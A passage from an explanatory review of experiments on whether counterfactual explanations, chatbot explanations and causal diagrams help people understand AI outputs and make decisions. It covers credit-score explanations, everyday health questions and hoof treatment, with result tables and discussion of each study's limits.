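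Seven of the nine participants assumed that the factors in a counterfactual had mattered most to the original score. But a counterfactual only identifies small changes that would have produced a different score, and those changes may not involve the most important factor. One participant reasoned that if a factor had to increase, "it must have contributed negatively to the result before." All nine also judged a factor's importance by the steepness of a curve that showed how the score would respond to changes in that factor.

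Giving people more explanations did not reliably correct their false assumptions. The researchers showed three kinds of explanation side by side, which together answered every question, but people tended to choose the one they found most intuitive. They either ignored the others or used them to confirm what they already thought. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation also left many false assumptions in place, because it never explained why the first explanation could not answer the question.

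The researchers then tested a different chatbot in an online study with 316 people. If someone asked for information that the explanation did not contain, this chatbot first pointed that out and then gave an explanation that contained it. A more limited version only pointed out that the information was missing. Participants practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two others without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

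| Practice with scores for each factor's importance | Right on answerable questions | Right on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and a brief description of it | 67.6% | 37% |
| Chatbot that pointed out unsupported conclusions | 79.2% | 50% |
| Chatbot that also supplied the missing information | 80.4% | 73% |

The last column is calculated from the overall scores and the scores on answerable questions. Scores on the answerable questions rose, whereas they would have fallen if the chatbots had simply taught people to respond "cannot tell" more often. Extra practice may explain part of the gain, because people with a chatbot had to ask it at least ten questions and spent five or six minutes longer on the study.

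The first group did poorly even though they had read what the explanation communicated. Describing what an explanation contains may do little to stop people from reading more into it. The note in the salary experiment, by contrast, stated what the explanations did not show. The credit study measured only whether people understood explanations. It did not test whether those who understood them better would also catch more wrong predictions.

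### True causes and worse decisions

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) found that true causal information often didn't help people make better decisions. American crowdworkers answered multiple-choice questions about everyday problems, with or without a diagram or short text about the relevant causes. The researchers were interested in algorithms that extract causal models from data, but their experiments had no AI adviser.

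In one question, Jane, a new college student, wanted to avoid gaining weight. The right answer was to maintain a healthy diet, and the wrong ones were to walk for half an hour every weekend, avoid friends or watch less television. In another, Bob had type 2 diabetes and usually met his friends for hamburgers. His best option was to order a grilled chicken salad and suggest a bike ride. Later questions were about retirement savings and preventing diabetes.

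| Question | Right without causal information | Right with causal information |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight, experiment 1 | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, experiment 3 | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without diabetes, experiment 2 | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people without diabetes, experiment 3 | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes, experiment 2 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
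| Retirement savings, experiment 4 | 70.3% | 58.0% |
| Preventing diabetes, people without diabetes, experiment 4 | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Preventing diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes, experiment 4 | 100% | 41.7% |

The last column gives the results for diagrams in the first three experiments and combines diagrams and text in the fourth. Causal text also lowered accuracy on Jane's question, to 82.7% in experiment 1 and 81.3% in experiment 3.

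Experiment 3 also measured confidence. On Jane's question, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% with a diagram. On Bob's question, it rose from 41.7% to 68.8% among people without diabetes. Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information makes people with experience less confident and less accurate, and often helps people without it. They suggest that experienced people have trouble fitting new information with what they already believe.

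The confidence and accuracy results for these two questions are solid, but comparing them means comparing different questions as well as people with different amounts of experience. Zheng and colleagues assumed that most people had experience managing their weight. The questions also left different amounts of room for improvement. Almost nine in ten people already knew what Jane should do, so a diagram could do little to improve accuracy and could easily distract people, whereas about three in ten got Bob's question wrong.

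Comparing people with different experience on the same question avoids this problem, but the groups with diabetes were very small. The fall from 61.5% (8 of 13 people without the diagram) to 50.0% (5 of 10 with it) could easily be chance. The fall from 100% (7 of 7 people) to 41.7% (5 of 12) is statistically significant, but Zheng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

The fourth experiment also weakens the conclusion about experience. Causal information made people worse at the question about retirement savings whether or not they had made such decisions before, and it didn't significantly help people without diabetes on the new diabetes question. People who thought they knew a lot generally did not score higher on tests of their knowledge, and for diabetes they scored slightly lower.

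Participants could read the diagrams, and got about 80% of the questions right when the diagrams or texts were about invented robots, aliens and conveyor belts, about which they had no prior beliefs. They also don't seem to have ignored the information in the everyday problems, since it changed their answers, and people with experience spent as long on the page as those without experience.

### Treating the symptom of a hoof problem

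One objection to these experiments is that most people could reject the wrong options without knowing the causes. *Treating symptoms or root causes* (Müller, 2026) therefore used a topic that participants knew nothing about, trimming horses' hooves. This study did not involve AI either.

The 47 participants saw five hoof problems, each with six possible treatments. In one problem, an overgrown part of the hoof acts as a lever and tears the neighbouring structures apart. Bacteria then cause an infection called thrush. Disinfecting the hoof removes the thrush for a few days. Trimming the overgrown part treats the cause, and an indirect treatment elsewhere on the hoof acts even earlier in the chain of causes. Other treatments were useless or harmful.

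For each problem, the 47 participants saw a different amount of causal information and then chose the treatment they thought was best. The table shows how many chose each kind. It combines two of the six treatments because both dealt directly with the cause and looked equally good to participants.

| Causal information | Symptom only | Cause, directly | Cause, indirectly | Useless or harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
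| None | 25 | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| Whether the treatment helps | 18 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Main mechanism as well | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Every step of the mechanism | 22 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Every step, within a diagram of other influences | 22 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

Telling people whether a treatment helped was enough to stop them from choosing useless or harmful ones. Adding details of the mechanism led more people to choose the indirect treatment, but mainly instead of the direct ones. The number of people who treated a cause, directly or indirectly, was highest when they knew only that the treatment worked (29), compared with 25 when they were given any description of the mechanism.

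Almost half the participants still chose to treat the symptom after seeing the full mechanism, compared with the quarter expected if they had picked at random among the four helpful treatments. Each participant made one choice at each level of information, and Müller did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the small shifts between the table's rows may be due to chance.

Participants may have had good reasons for their choice. An infected hoof needs disinfecting even if the infection will return, and the instructions did not tell them to look for a lasting solution. The problem description also established that the hoof had thrush, but not that it was overgrown. Some participants were surprised afterwards that they hadn't noticed they were treating a symptom. Others said they preferred a treatment with only one step between it and the problem. Several earlier studies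 found a preference for treating root causes instead, and Müller leaves the reason open.

### Why beliefs can change more than choices

A sentence about an office plant can mislead people while an accurate diagram of a hoof barely changes their decisions, partly because the salary experiment asked for ratings and the hoof experiment also asked for a choice. Müller's participants rated every treatment from −5 to 5. When they learned that the indirect treatment worked, its average rating rose from −0.4 to 3.4, but they still preferred another treatment, and the number who chose the indirect one fell from two to one.

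The same could be true of Tom's office plant. Tešić and Hahn's participants rated each change separately, so they might have become more willing to recommend the plant even if nearly all of them would still have chosen the degree. Their experiments are evidence that counterfactuals can create unjustified beliefs, but not that people would act on those beliefs when a better option was available.

People also have to do more with true information than with false information before it visibly affects their decisions. They can adopt a false belief just by accepting it, but to make a better decision they have to apply a general fact to a specific case and compare several options. For example, people can know that exercise affects weight without knowing whether a short walk every weekend is enough. In Zheng and colleagues' first experiment, the share of people who chose the walk rose from 9.1%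 to 14.5% with causal information, which may have made a weak option look better.

Causal information can be more useful when it helps people decide what to check. Müller cites a 2013 study in which causal diagrams helped clinicians and novices judge which symptoms were most informative for diagnosing a mental disorder. With a diagram, they relied on symptoms from different causal chains instead of several closely related ones.

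The causal explanation in the satellite experiment may have worked in a similar way. It made a claim about one building that people could check against the image, whereas the diagrams of weight and hooves described causes in general. People can be good at spotting a false claim about a particular case but poor at using true general knowledge, so the weak results for diagrams are not strong evidence against using causal explanations to expose mistakes. They give more reason to doubt that reading such explanations will make people better at diagnosis.

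We still don't know whether a false belief learned from an explanation later leads people to accept a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who has learned a false sign of pneumonia from an AI might well trust a later diagnosis based on the same sign, but none of these experiments tested this.
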